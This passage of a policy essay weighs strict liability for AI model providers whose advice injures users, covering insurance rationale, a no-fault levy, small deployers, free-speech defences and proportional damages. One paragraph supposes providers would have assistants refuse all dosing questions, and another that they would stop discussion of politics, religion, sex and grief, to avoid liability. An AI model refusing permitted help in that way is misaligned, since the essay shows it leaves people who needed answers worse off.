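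The classic argument for strict liability comes from Roger Traynor, a California judge, in a 1944 case about an exploding Coca-Cola bottle. He argued that an injury can ruin the person who suffers it, while the manufacturer can insure against the risk and spread the cost over all its customers. Suppose an assistant with 10 million users seriously injures 100 of them a year, and each injury costs $1 million. Spread evenly, the cost is $10 per user per year.

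The provider is also best placed to prevent the injuries, since it can test its app and has the logs. A company that has to pay for every injury has a reason to keep looking for fixes even after it has done what a court would call reasonable. Competition gives it little reason to do so, because customers cannot tell that the advice was bad.

A serious objection to A5607 is that it would hold an assistant to a higher standard than the professional it stands in for, since a pharmacist who gives wrong advice despite taking proper care is not liable for it. One reply is that other pharmacists can question her about what she did and judge whether it was careful, whereas a user cannot easily find out how a company tested its model. That is a reason to make the company prove that it was careful, but it does not show that a careful company should pay.

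Strict liability might also lead providers to help less. A provider would pay for the injuries its answers cause but earn nothing for those they prevent. If its dosing answers injured 100 children but kept 300 others from being injured by worse guesses, refusing all such questions would save it money, and 200 more children would be hurt. The Consumer Federation of America's *The People-First Chatbot Bill* says that the model bill does not outlaw chatbots, which is true but does not address this incentive. American vaccine policy offers a better approach. When lawsuits drove manufacturers out of the market in the 1980s, Congress set up a fund, financed by a small tax on each dose, that compensates injured people without proof of fault. A similar levy on assistants could compensate injured users without making every dosing question a financial risk for the company.

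Small providers may struggle most. An insurer will charge a start-up with no safety record more than it charges Google, and a charity that runs a housing chatbot on someone else's model may get no cover at all. Goldman raised the possibility that lawsuits could "extinguish the AI industry". Lawsuits seem unlikely to put the largest companies out of business, but the charity is at greater risk. A legislator could let small deployers pass claims on to the developer, or set up a shared insurance pool. Exempting them outright would be worse, because a small company's chatbot can hurt a user as badly as a large company's.

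The last objection concerns speech. Character.AI's motion to dismiss, quoted in slides from George Mason University (2026), compared Garcia's claims to failed lawsuits over music, films and video games. OpenAI has also raised a free speech defence in a case about a shooting at Florida State University, judging by Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. If companies had to pay whenever words contributed to an injury, they would have good reason to stop their assistants from discussing politics, religion, sex and grief. But patients have long been able to sue doctors over bad advice, which is also speech, and an assistant's advice about one child's dose is more like a consultation than a film.

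Strict liability seems best suited to physical injuries from answers that can be checked against an official source, such as a dose that contradicts the medicine's leaflet. The defect in such an answer is plain, and the company could have found it by testing. Strict liability is much harder to justify for a long conversation about someone's marriage, where people disagree about what a good answer would have been.

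Removing the need to prove carelessness would still leave the 600 families with nothing, because each would have to prove that the app caused its loss. A court could instead award each family a share of its loss equal to the chance that the app was responsible. If each had lost £12,000, each would receive £2,000, and the company would pay £1.2 million in total, which equals the losses from the 100 injuries the app caused. Courts seldom do this, though a California court did something similar in 1980 for women who could not identify the manufacturer of the drug that had harmed them, dividing the damages by market share. For an assistant, the calculation would depend on how often it gave the wrong answer and what happened to the people who followed it. The company could get the first figure from its logs, but somebody would have to collect data on what happened to users.
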